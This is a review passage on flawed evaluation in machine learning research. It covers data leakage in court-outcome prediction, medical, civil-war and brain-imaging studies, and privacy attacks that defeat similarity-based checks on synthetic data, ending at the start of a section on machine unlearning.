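Suppose an employee says that a manager dismissed her for complaining about safety, and the employer says that she was often late. The judgment may say "the claimant was late on eleven occasions and received two warnings" and barely mention the complaint. A reader could make a good guess at the verdict from that sentence. A model can learn to make the same guess, and it will score well on any test made from other judgments. But a lawyer using the model before the hearing can give it only the two conflicting stories, without the judgment's wording to guess from.

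The European Court of Human Rights publishes summaries of some applications soon after it receives them, often long before it rules. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, compared models that used these early summaries with models that used the facts in final judgments. The best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries.

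The 12 papers with suitable data reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Seven of them used text, such as complaints or legal briefs. Others used coded facts about each case, such as those in a US Supreme Court database with 240 variables that experts had filled in by hand.

The inflated scores could mislead people outside research. Medvedeva and McBride describe a public website, built for an academic project, that makes predictions for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases from claims that users type in. Its developers had not trained or tested the system on claims written by users. If a system like this counted as high-risk under the AI Act, its provider would have to declare its accuracy, but a figure measured on final judgments would not apply to users, who have no judgment yet when they type in their claims.

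### Leakage or a different task

Researchers disagree about what to call this problem. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, call it leakage, because the model has access to the answer. They also say that the papers solve a different and less useful problem than they claim to. Their statement that the models use text containing the verdict is a little stronger than Medvedeva and McBride's survey supports. The survey found that most systems use the facts section, and only some also use the court's reasoning.

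Medvedeva and McBride put more weight on the difference in task. In machine learning, "prediction" can mean labelling any example the model has not seen, even a case a court decided ten years ago. Lawyers use the word for events that have not happened yet. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), by Medvedeva and two colleagues, proposed separate names for finding a verdict in a text, sorting past judgments by outcome and forecasting future judgments.

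Whether researchers call the problem leakage or a different task affects what they should do next. If it is leakage, they can remove phrases that reveal the outcome and keep using published judgments. If the task is different, removing phrases is not enough, because the judgment's account of the facts still reflects the decision. Researchers would then need documents from before the decision, at least for testing. Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training on judgments, as long as the test uses only such documents. They consider the most reliable test to be forecasting pending cases and waiting for the courts to rule.

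Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested the first remedy on 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. Their models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had extracted from the judgment. The models then predicted a win, a loss or another outcome. The researchers also used a language model to pick out, from a list of 5,000 three-word phrases, 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

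The table gives the results on 1,128 claims that a legal expert had labelled. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, here multiplied by 100.

| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases hidden during the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
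| Legal experts who read the same summaries | about 51 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the experts, but the retrained model did almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are usable if researchers check them for leaks.

The experiment is good evidence that obvious giveaways did not account for most of the score, but weaker evidence that the model could forecast a new case. When two legal experts checked 30 of the phrases, they agreed with each other on 73% of them, while one agreed with the language model on only 67% and the other on only 53%. The list probably missed some giveaways and may include phrases that are not leaks, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which is close to the ordinary name of a claim over unpaid wages. Even with every suspicious phrase removed, the model's input would still be the tribunal's own account of the facts.

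Watson and colleagues also raise the fair objection that early documents in the human rights experiment lack some information that later influences the court. The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 may therefore be partly due to missing facts and not only to the removal of leaks. This matters more to anyone studying how courts decide than to a lawyer advising a client, who has to work with the incomplete documents.

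### Court forecasts since the survey

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) have since followed the survey's main recommendation in a much larger study, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, which covers 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Their model made a new forecast each time someone filed a document, using only what was on record at that point. They removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began.

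The model predicted which of three possible outcomes would occur and was right 61% of the time. The most common outcome, a loss for the plaintiff, made up 44% of cases. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. So some lawsuits are very predictable from the court record, but a tool that reported only its best forecasts would give a false picture of the others. Lera and colleagues found that business and intellectual property disputes were among the hardest to predict.

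Other researchers still use decided cases. *NyayaRAG* (2025) extracted the facts from 56,387 Indian judgments to "simulate realistic courtroom scenarios". In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied whether the judge's identity affects the result, using a language model to extract details from 10,306 French appeal cases about where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on the rulings of a single judge reached F1 scores of up to 92.85%. Past judgments can help answer Zambrano's question, but the scores do not show how well a parent could forecast a ruling.

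Zambrano's paper also makes a compliance claim, which is unusual in this literature. French law forbids reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their work. The study replaced each name with an ordinary French word before linking the judge to any outcomes, "to ensure compliance with French privacy laws". The paper describes that procedure in detail, which supports a claim about how the study was designed but does not settle whether replacing names satisfies a ban on comparing judges. A high F1 score would not settle that either, nor would it show whether the judges can be identified. The paper also lists the court, years of service in the data and number of cases for 13 judges, which might help someone with access to the judgments identify them.

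### What vision and language papers measure

Leakage makes a score too high, but even an accurate score can fail to measure what the law is about. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied which measures researchers choose. They sampled 100 papers on language from a leading conference (20 per year from 2017 to 2021), 75 from a major computer vision conference between 2019 and 2021, and 25 from a 2021 conference on medical images. For each paper, they recorded the measures used, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data, and whether its authors reported any uncertainty.

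Of the 200 papers, 195 tested a model. The most common types of measure were accuracy, used in 76 papers, and F1 or its equivalents for images, used in 74. Both accuracy and F1 treat a false alarm and a missed case as interchangeable, so they are a poor fit for rules that treat these errors differently.

Most papers also tested their models under favourable conditions. In 175 of the 195, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 included a test on data from a different distribution. Only 26 reported error bars or a similar range, and 31 tested for statistical significance. None of the 73 vision papers tested for significance, although phrases like "significantly better" were common across the sample.

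Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses. A paper that reports only a single overall accuracy figure, however high, gives no evidence about indirect discrimination.

Many of the 195 teams wanted to know whether a new method learns better than an old one, and a single score on a shared test set is a reasonable way to find out. Hutchinson and colleagues wrote their paper to warn developers against using the same score to decide whether a system is fit for a hospital or an employer. Their sample is several years old and comes from conferences that reward new methods, so it can't show how companies test products today.

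### Medical models and recommendations for use

Medical reviewers often rate a study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or analysis distorted the result. Among other things, they look for external validation, a test on patients from a different place, time or population than the training data. A model that hasn't been tested this way may have learned patterns that hold only at one hospital or on one scanner.

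The most useful count for judging compliance claims compares what authors recommended with the evidence they had. Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 articles from 2018 and 2019 on medical prediction models, and *REFORMS* summarises their results. In 86 articles, the authors recommended using the model in clinical practice, but 74 of those contained no external validation. In 13 articles, the authors recommended the model for a different setting or population, and 11 of those contained no external validation. Some teams may have published a validation elsewhere, which the review would not have counted.

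Papers that recommend clinical use draw a conclusion about other patients from a score on one group. This is not a claim to meet a legal rule, but the reasoning has the same structure. The articles are seven or eight years old, so they describe the field before the current generation of models. *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning* suggests that the habit persists, since more than 65% of the studies it covers relied on cross-validation within data from a single source.

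Another review in *REFORMS* deals with class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Vandewiele and colleagues examined 24 papers that tried to predict premature birth. In 11 of them, the researchers added examples of the rare outcome before separating the training and test data, instead of adding them only to the training set afterward. In all, 21 of the 24 papers had this or another kind of leakage.

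Omitting patient demographics can also undermine a claim of equal treatment. Bozkurt and colleagues reviewed 164 studies that trained models on electronic health records and found that 64% did not report patients' race or ethnicity and 92% did not report socioeconomic status. Readers of those papers could not tell whether the training data included enough patients from a given group, let alone whether the model worked for them.

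### The limits of reading papers

Two reviews of brain imaging studies show how much a review's count depends on its criteria. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, only two of 44 studies met all three conditions for credible results. The reviews covered different studies, which may explain some of the gap. But the first assessed only leakage, based on how papers described dividing their data, while the second required each study to meet three conditions at once. The pass rate for any one of those conditions would have been higher.

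The favourable review also concedes that unclear descriptions of preprocessing can hide subtler leaks. This limits every survey that relies on the text of papers. A team may sincerely report that it kept its test data separate when its code did not. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran studies that predicted civil wars, they found errors that nobody could have caught by reading the papers. A reviewer may also mark down a sound study because its methods are poorly explained.

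Reviewers don't pick their fields at random. Racz and Csukly were suspicious because many papers on schizophrenia reported accuracies above 95%, well beyond estimates for standard clinical diagnosis. People have less reason to check a field with modest scores, so the high rates of leakage in reviewed fields are a poor guide to the rates in other fields.

These surveys did not separate papers that claim compliance from papers that do not. Authors who cite a law may test more carefully, or they may have more reason to want a good score. Readers can't tell which from the counts, because most of the papers counted claim only that a model is accurate.

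## Re-analyses of single studies

In a re-analysis, a second team repeats a published analysis with the errors corrected. Comparing the two results shows how the errors arose and how much they added to the score, whereas a survey can only count the papers that contain them. Re-analyses don't show how common such errors are, because researchers usually pick papers that already look suspicious. The four cases below involve claims about accuracy, not law, but an inflated score also weakens any compliance claim that relies on it.

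### Four papers on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan chose their papers more systematically than most, by searching for work on predicting civil war published between 2016 and May 2021. Of the 124 papers they found, 15 focused on predicting civil war and tested a model on separate data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found leakage in four. These four were the only ones to claim that newer machine learning methods beat logistic regression, an older statistical method. All four appeared in leading political science journals.

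The first of them, a 2016 article by David Muchlinski and three colleagues, used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The article did not mention that more than 95% of the values in its test data were missing. Seventy of the 90 variables were blank in every row. The team imputed the missing values, or filled them in with estimates, for the training and test data together. The program they used based its estimates partly on the outcome, war or peace, so the estimate for a country's agricultural exports depended partly on whether a war had started there.

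This leaked the outcome into the imputed data. In the original training data, the export figures for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed figures did not overlap at all, and those for peace clustered in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in this range indicate peace, but logistic regression gained less from the leak because it can only treat a factor as steadily raising or lowering the risk.

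Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with 2,000 artificial cases and one variable loosely linked to war. The best possible rule would classify about 69% of them correctly. They deleted some of the values, filled them in by the same method and tested a random forest. The more values they deleted, the higher its measured accuracy.

Two of the other papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), reused the imputed data set that Muchlinski's team had released, which contained the error. Wang also mixed the years, so some models were trained on later years and tested on earlier ones. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake in an article mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions. Their inputs for predicting civil war included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress, which are nearly the same as the outcome.

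The table compares each paper's favoured newer method with the best logistic regression model. The first three rows use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

| Paper | Measure | Newer method, published | Newer method, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
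|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The fall in the last row means that the error rate more than doubled, from 1.0% to 2.6%. Kaufman's team had compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a rule that repeats each country's outcome from the year before. It was right 97.5% of the time, and no model beat it after the correction.

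The corrected scores are not good estimates of how well anyone can predict civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is poor even after proper imputation. On their project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they add that a failure of this kind shows that the evidence falls short or that the claim holds more narrowly than stated, not that the claim is wrong. Narayanan also says there that he has had several such failures in his own work.

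A paper without leakage can also give weak evidence. Another of the 12, by Blair and Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the same paper.

### Why reading the papers was not enough

Kapoor and Narayanan write in the preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that reading the papers could not have revealed any of the four errors. The case of Muchlinski's article supports this view, since specialists had already examined the article closely and missed the imputation error.

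The journal *Political Analysis* had published a forum on the article. In his introduction, *Adventures in Replication*, the journal's editor, Gill (2018), explains that two separate letters about the article's technical problems arrived in 2017. One, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, showed that Muchlinski's team had used the same round of cross-validation to tune the model and to estimate its error, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The other, by Wang, criticised the article's methods but reused its faulty data.

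Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues answered both letters in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018) and released revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan found the imputation error in the revised code too. They later sent drafts of their own study to researchers whose work they had examined. In the acknowledgement, they thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for "quick and helpful responses" but don't mention whether the three agreed with the criticism.

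A reader of the 2016 article could not tell how much of the test data was blank, or that the team had filled in the blanks before separating out the test data. That information was in the data and the code. If a hospital or a defence contractor keeps both confidential, outsiders can't make this kind of check.

### Artificial patients in the test data

In 2008, researchers released 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 ended early. The 24 papers on premature birth mentioned earlier all used these recordings, and many reported near-perfect scores on a problem that doctors still find difficult.

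In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 11 studies that had oversampled the data before splitting it and eight that had tested their models on a smaller selection of the recordings without justifying it. Two more had cut recordings into segments, so parts of the same recording could end up in both the training and test data. Vandewiele and colleagues considered the other three studies sound.

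Oversampling means adding examples of the rare outcome so that a model does not learn to ignore it. A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial examples. It takes a real rare case, finds a similar rare case, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them. If a researcher applies it to all 300 recordings, the following happens:

1. SMOTE creates 224 artificial preterm recordings, so that there are 262 of each kind.
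2. Each real preterm recording contributes to about 12 artificial ones on average, about six as the starting point and six as the partner. Some of these are near-copies of it.
3. The researcher divides all 524 recordings at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth.
4. When a real preterm recording lands in the test part, about 11 of the 12 artificial recordings made from it are in the training data, already labelled "preterm". The model can succeed by noticing the similarity.
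5. About 85% of the preterm recordings in the test are artificial, so the score mostly describes pregnancies that never existed.

Splitting the data first and then oversampling only the training set avoids these problems, because the artificial recordings contain nothing from the test cases and every test case is a real pregnancy.

To show how large the effect can be, Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 cases from random numbers and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was no real pattern to learn. A model had an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

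They then rebuilt the 11 studies, programming more than 50 kinds of measurement. Where a paper left out a detail, they made the choice most favourable to that paper. They could get close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split. Seven of the studies had reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The rebuilt versions scored 0.92 to 0.99 with this error and 0.47 to 0.62 without it. Even after they tried 19 oversampling methods and tuned each one, the best AUC for any of the 11 was 0.65.

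When Vandewiele and colleagues used oversampling correctly, it improved the AUC of all 11 rebuilt models by about 2 to 11 percentage points, so oversampling itself was not the problem.

This evidence is less direct than in the civil war case, because Vandewiele and colleagues inferred the error from their own reconstructions instead of finding it in the original code. Their versions may differ slightly from the originals, but small differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.99 to 0.54, and all 11 reconstructions showed the same pattern. The three sound studies also had much more modest results. In one, a new measurement raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60. Another reported 89% accuracy on a subset where always predicting a birth at term would be 86% accurate.

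One reviewer of Vandewiele and colleagues' paper said the errors were quite obvious. Vandewiele and colleagues agreed, and said the main value of their work was to show how many studies with an obvious flaw had passed review at high-profile journals. They report no corrections by those journals and no replies from the researchers who conducted the studies.

### Brain scans and suicidal thoughts

In October 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that they could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. During the scans, participants thought about 30 words, such as "death" and "carefree". The main analysis covered 17 people who had had suicidal thoughts and 17 who had not. The researchers trained a model on 33 of the 34, used it to predict which group the remaining person belonged to, and repeated this for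 each person. The model correctly classified 15 of those who had had suicidal thoughts and 16 of those who had not, an accuracy of 91%.

The final model used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021) argued in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* that Just's team had found these by searching for the combination that worked best on all 34 people. If so, each person left out of the training had already helped to choose the features, which is the same error as in the textbook example with 5,000 random features. There are nearly 12 billion ways to choose that many words and regions. A step-by-step search tries only a small fraction of them, but it can easily find some that fit 34 people by luck.

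Verstynen and Körding re-ran the model with the shared code and data, removing the selected features in stages.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selected words and selected regions, as published | 91% |
| Selected words, all regions | 65% |
| All words, selected regions | 59% |
| All words, all regions | 41% |

They consider only the last version unbiased. An accuracy of 41% means 14 correct answers out of 34, and coin tosses would do that badly or worse about one time in five. The result is no evidence that the scans reveal suicidal thoughts. But the sample is too small to rule out a weak signal, and a model that uses all the words and regions may have too many irrelevant inputs to find one.

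Dukart, Eickhoff and two colleagues (2021) had found related problems in the same data. They identified six settings in the code, such as the minimum size of a brain region, that Just's team had fixed without reporting any search for the best value. All six were set to the value that gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered accuracy substantially. They also criticised the team for leaving more than half of the 79 participants out of the main analysis.

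Just's team defended the work in a published reply, while acknowledging the small sample, and said that a larger study was under way. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Verstynen reread the paper in 2020 while looking for examples for a data science course. Its description of how the team chose features made him suspect leakage, but it took weeks of work with the code to support the suspicion. He emailed Just's team that April and submitted a critique to the journal in the summer.

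The critique had been with the journal for about two and a half years when Verstynen learned that the paper would be retracted. While revising their response to the critique, Just's team had confirmed that the method was flawed. They retracted the paper in April 2023, explaining that the features "were tuned to that particular dataset" and that the accuracy was therefore too high. Eickhoff would have preferred to keep the paper online beside the critiques.

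The two sides still disagreed about how much of the finding remained valid. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), Just said that the error "overestimated the strength of the main finding" but that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable". Neither the statement nor the retraction notice included a corrected accuracy. Only a test on new people could resolve the disagreement, and the journal's reviewers had asked for one before publication.

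According to review records obtained by Retraction Watch, the editor rejected the paper in July 2017 and invited a new version if Just's team repeated the study with new participants. The journal published the paper three months later without new participants. Instead, the team tested the model on 21 people left out of the main analysis and presented its 87% accuracy as a replication. All 21 had had suicidal thoughts. The team did not test the model on the 24 excluded people who had not, so the result could not show how often the model would wrongly flag someone new.

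By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 134 times, and its findings had helped Just and a co-author win a $3.8 million federal grant for a larger study. The university's press release, Rea (2017), *CMU, Pitt Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts*, now opens with a notice of the retraction but still calls the approach "innovative and promising".

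### Gesture recognition for drone rescue

A rescue drone that recognizes gestures has to work for people who weren't in its training data. In 2021, Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi described a system that extracts the positions of 18 body joints from each video frame and uses them to identify one of ten gestures. Two of these, "Attention" and "Cancel", let a person start and end communication with the drone. They recorded six people, used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported a test accuracy of 99.09%.

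Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, argues that the same six people were almost certainly in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if a researcher splits the frames at random, many test frames will have a close match in the training data. The model can also learn each person's proportions and way of moving. Varga points out that the training and test scores rose almost together and that the model made very few mistakes, which is unusual for a test on people it has not seen before. Varga also gave the paper to six language models, which reached the same diagnosis.

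Liu and Szirányi's paper does not describe the split in detail, so Varga inferred it. The 10% test set supports the inference, because holding out one of the six people would have made it about 17% of the data if they had contributed similar amounts.

Varga did not re-run the system, so it is unknown how much of the 99% would remain without this fault. In the six schizophrenia papers that split the same data both ways, the fault raised average accuracy by about 11 percentage points, but the effect could be larger or smaller for gestures.

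Liu and Szirányi could have trained the model on five people, tested it on the sixth and repeated this for each person. That would be a fair test, but with only six people, even a perfect result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39% among new people.

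## Attack experiments on claims of privacy compliance

Researchers can test a claim about privacy by trying to disprove it. If a hospital publishes a data set as anonymous and an outsider works out which patients it came from, the claim was wrong. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the claim is right, since someone else may have a better attack.

Most of the experiments below concern synthetic data, which developers produce with a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real people's records. The generator can reproduce some of what was in those records. Synthetic data may therefore not be anonymous, and the GDPR may still apply, even though no synthetic record belongs to a real person.

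### How often authors verify what they say about privacy

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, examined how researchers handle this assumption. They collected 18,205 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICML, NeurIPS and ACL, three leading conferences on machine learning and language, and searched the full texts for keywords in three groups:

1. **Synthetic data.** A paper counted as using synthetic data if it contained an explicit phrase such as "synthetic dataset", or a weaker one such as "pseudo-labels" close to a word like "data" or "samples". Papers that only ran simulations did not count.
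2. **Privacy language.** This group included "privacy-preserving", "GDPR", "personal data", "confidential" and any word beginning with "anonym".
3. **Verification.** A paper counted if it mentioned a formal method such as differential privacy, or a type of attack such as membership inference.

At all three conferences, a substantial fraction of the papers that used synthetic data also used privacy language without any sign of verification. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers with synthetic data combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. Zhao and colleagues caution that nearly every paper with synthetic data at NeurIPS contained privacy language, which they attribute mainly to the ethics and reproducibility statements that the conference requires.

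Keyword searches also produce errors in both directions. A link to an anonymous code repository would match "anonym", although it is unrelated to data privacy. The search also counted "epsilon", "delta" and "Laplace" as signs of a formal privacy method, but these words are common in mathematical papers on any subject. The audit is therefore better evidence that verification is uncommon than of its exact frequency. It also counts words rather than compliance claims, so a paper that mentions the GDPR only to explain why real data were unavailable would be grouped with one that says its data comply with it.

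Companies claim privacy compliance more openly. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) lists 12 firms that sell synthetic data tools, 11 of which claimed to comply with laws such as the GDPR. Five of the 12 did not offer differential privacy and relied on checking how similar the synthetic records were to the real ones.

### Distance as a proxy for privacy

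The most popular of these checks is distance to closest record (DCR). The developer first sets aside some real records, known as the holdout set, that the generator never sees. The test then has three steps:

1. For each synthetic record, find the most similar training record and measure the distance between them, usually by adding up the differences across all columns.
2. Do the same for each holdout record.
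3. Compare the 5th percentiles of the two lists of distances. The synthetic data pass if theirs is at least as large.

The reasoning behind distance to closest record (DCR) is that holdout records cannot be copies of the training data, so synthetic records that are no closer to it are probably not copies either. Developers often add a test that counts exact matches and another that compares the distances to the closest and second-closest records. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes DCR as "quantitative and easily interpretable". DCR also requires little computation, while a thorough attack can require training thousands of models.

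Like overall accuracy, the 5th percentile can hide rare failures. In a release of 1,000 synthetic records, it is roughly the 50th-smallest distance, so the release could pass with 40 near-copies of real patients' records if the other records were far enough away. Ganev and De Cristofaro built an extreme example from artificial data that passed all three tests. It contained a slightly altered copy of every outlier in the training data and a large number of identical, ordinary records.

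A second example uses the holdout records themselves as the "synthetic" data. These records pass the test automatically because it compares them with themselves, but publishing them would expose everyone in the holdout set.

### Attacks on data that passed the test

These examples show that the test can fail, but a real generator might never produce such data. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) therefore attacked data from real generators. They used membership inference, in which an attacker who already knows a person's details tries to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. A correct guess can be harmful when the data set covers a sensitive group. If all the records come from HIV patients, for example, membership reveals a diagnosis.

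The main experiment combined three established generators with three public data sets, two from censuses and one from a bank. For each of the nine combinations, the team chose 100 unusual records and attacked each one separately:

1. They trained 1,000 generators on similar data, half with the target record and half without it.
2. They produced a synthetic data set from each generator and counted how many synthetic records matched the target on random selections of columns.
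3. They trained a classifier to tell from these counts whether the target had been in the training data.
4. They tested the classifier on 1,000 new generators, again with the target in half of the training sets.

In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic data set passed all three similarity tests. In the other two, 12% and 0.4% of the data sets failed. Yet in most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. In the combination with the 12% failure rate, the attack worked as well on the data sets that passed as on the full collection, so passing the tests did not indicate lower risk.

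The team had picked records they expected to be vulnerable, which could exaggerate the risk. To check, they attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. For the other 800, the attack did little or no better than guessing. An average over everyone would therefore look reassuring, even though a few people faced a high risk.

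The most exposed record in the main experiment belonged to the only person in a US census data set whose country of origin was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic data sets when the training data included this record, and in none when the team left it out. An attacker who knew that the value was unique could look for it in the synthetic data. The distance tests missed this leak because country was only one of 15 columns and counted no more than the others. The synthetic records containing the value were not the ones closest to the real record.

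Yao and colleagues also attacked 20 diffusion models, a newer type of generator, whose synthetic data sets all passed the DCR test. They measured the share of training members that each attack identified without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. An attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of members for most models and more than 10% for some. An attack with access to the models' internal parameters identified more than 20% for all ten models of one type and for over half of the other type.

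Base rates matter in interpreting these figures, as they do for other detectors. Half of the people in the test were members, and zero errors among 200 non-members is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate of up to 1.5%. If an attacker screened 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were members, and caught 20% of the members, the attacker would have 200 correct matches and perhaps as many as 1,500 wrong ones. The experiment still shows that the data leak information about individuals, but not how often a real attacker would be right.

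Other kinds of synthetic data leak too. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) attacked text generated by language models fine-tuned on private documents. Their attacks did significantly better than guessing, even without access to the models. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) studied four training methods that use synthetic data without a formal guarantee and reached very different conclusions about how well each protected privacy. The use of synthetic data is therefore not enough by itself to support a privacy claim.

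### When the privacy check leaks the data

The similarity tests can also leak information themselves. Some vendors let customers run the tests on any synthetic data set and see the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed how to exploit this with two requests. The attacker asks for the number of exact matches between a synthetic data set and the training data, then adds the target's record to the synthetic data set and asks again. If the number changes, the target was in the training data.

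This attack was always right against the five generators tested, and it took under a second. Three standard membership attacks on the same target record had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57 against PrivBayes, one of those generators. A team that ran only the standard attacks could have concluded that the record was safe.

A second attack, ReconSyn, rebuilds entire records that the attacker has never seen. The attacker generates synthetic records, uses the scores to find those close to a real person's, and changes one column at a time until the distance falls to zero. The attack recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data, depending on the generator and data set. On one census data set, waiting for the generator to produce exact copies alone recovered 0% to 44% of the outliers, and adding the column-by-column search raised this to between 78% and 95%.

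ReconSyn only works if the attacker can submit altered data and see the scores. It is therefore strong evidence against tools that allow this, but weaker evidence about a hospital that releases one data set and keeps its scores private.

### Differential privacy as a stated bound

Differential privacy takes a different approach, by limiting how much one person's data can affect what comes out of a procedure such as training a model. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except for one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

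P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the size of the permitted effect, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training. The condition covers every person in the data, including the most unusual, and every possible attack on the output, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

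| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that many real deployments use values of the privacy parameter ε between 1 and 20, and that there is no agreement on which values are safe. Real attacks are often much less successful than the differential privacy bound allows, so a model with an ε of 10 may still be hard to attack, but its formal guarantee is very weak. A paper that says only that its model is "differentially private" omits ε, the most important number for judging the claim.

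Authors also need to say whether the privacy guarantee covers a single record or all of a person's records. If a patient has ten visits in the data and the guarantee covers single visits with an ε of 1, the guarantee for all ten visits together can be as weak as an ε of 10.

Ganev and De Cristofaro report that noise added to protect privacy usually reduces accuracy most for outliers and small groups, because hiding an unusual person takes more noise. Adding noise to strengthen a privacy claim may therefore weaken a claim about discrimination, so authors who make both claims should test them on the same version of the system.

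### Auditing whether the code delivers the bound

A mathematical proof of differential privacy covers the algorithm, but the program that implements it may have bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes errors in many implementations of model training methods and synthetic data generators. For one standard technique, earlier reviews had found that most of the implementations they examined were not differentially private at all.

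An audit tests a program's privacy claim by running the program. The auditor adds an unusual record, called a canary, to some of the training sets and uses an attack to guess which outputs came from those sets. For example, a developer might claim an ε of 1 and a δ of zero. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 500 of the first group and 50 of the second. The ratio is 10, but an ε of 1 allows a ratio of at most 2.7. The result would require an ε of at least 2.3, or about 2 after allowing for chance, so the program does not meet the developer's claim.

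If the attack finds nothing, the program may be sound or the attack may be weak. Annamalai and colleagues say that an audit that finds no violation gives users assurance at some level of confidence, but that audits of complex methods often produce estimates far below the theoretical limit and so miss bugs. Early audits needed millions of runs. Newer ones can use a single run, but for the most common way of training neural networks with differential privacy, no audit yet gives a close estimate with little computation and without modifying the program. An audit complements a proof because it can catch a program that exceeds the limit the proof sets.

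### Machine unlearning and the right to erasure

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record is the surest remedy, but it takes too much computation for large models. Machine unlearning methods are meant to produce a similar result by adjusting the existing model.

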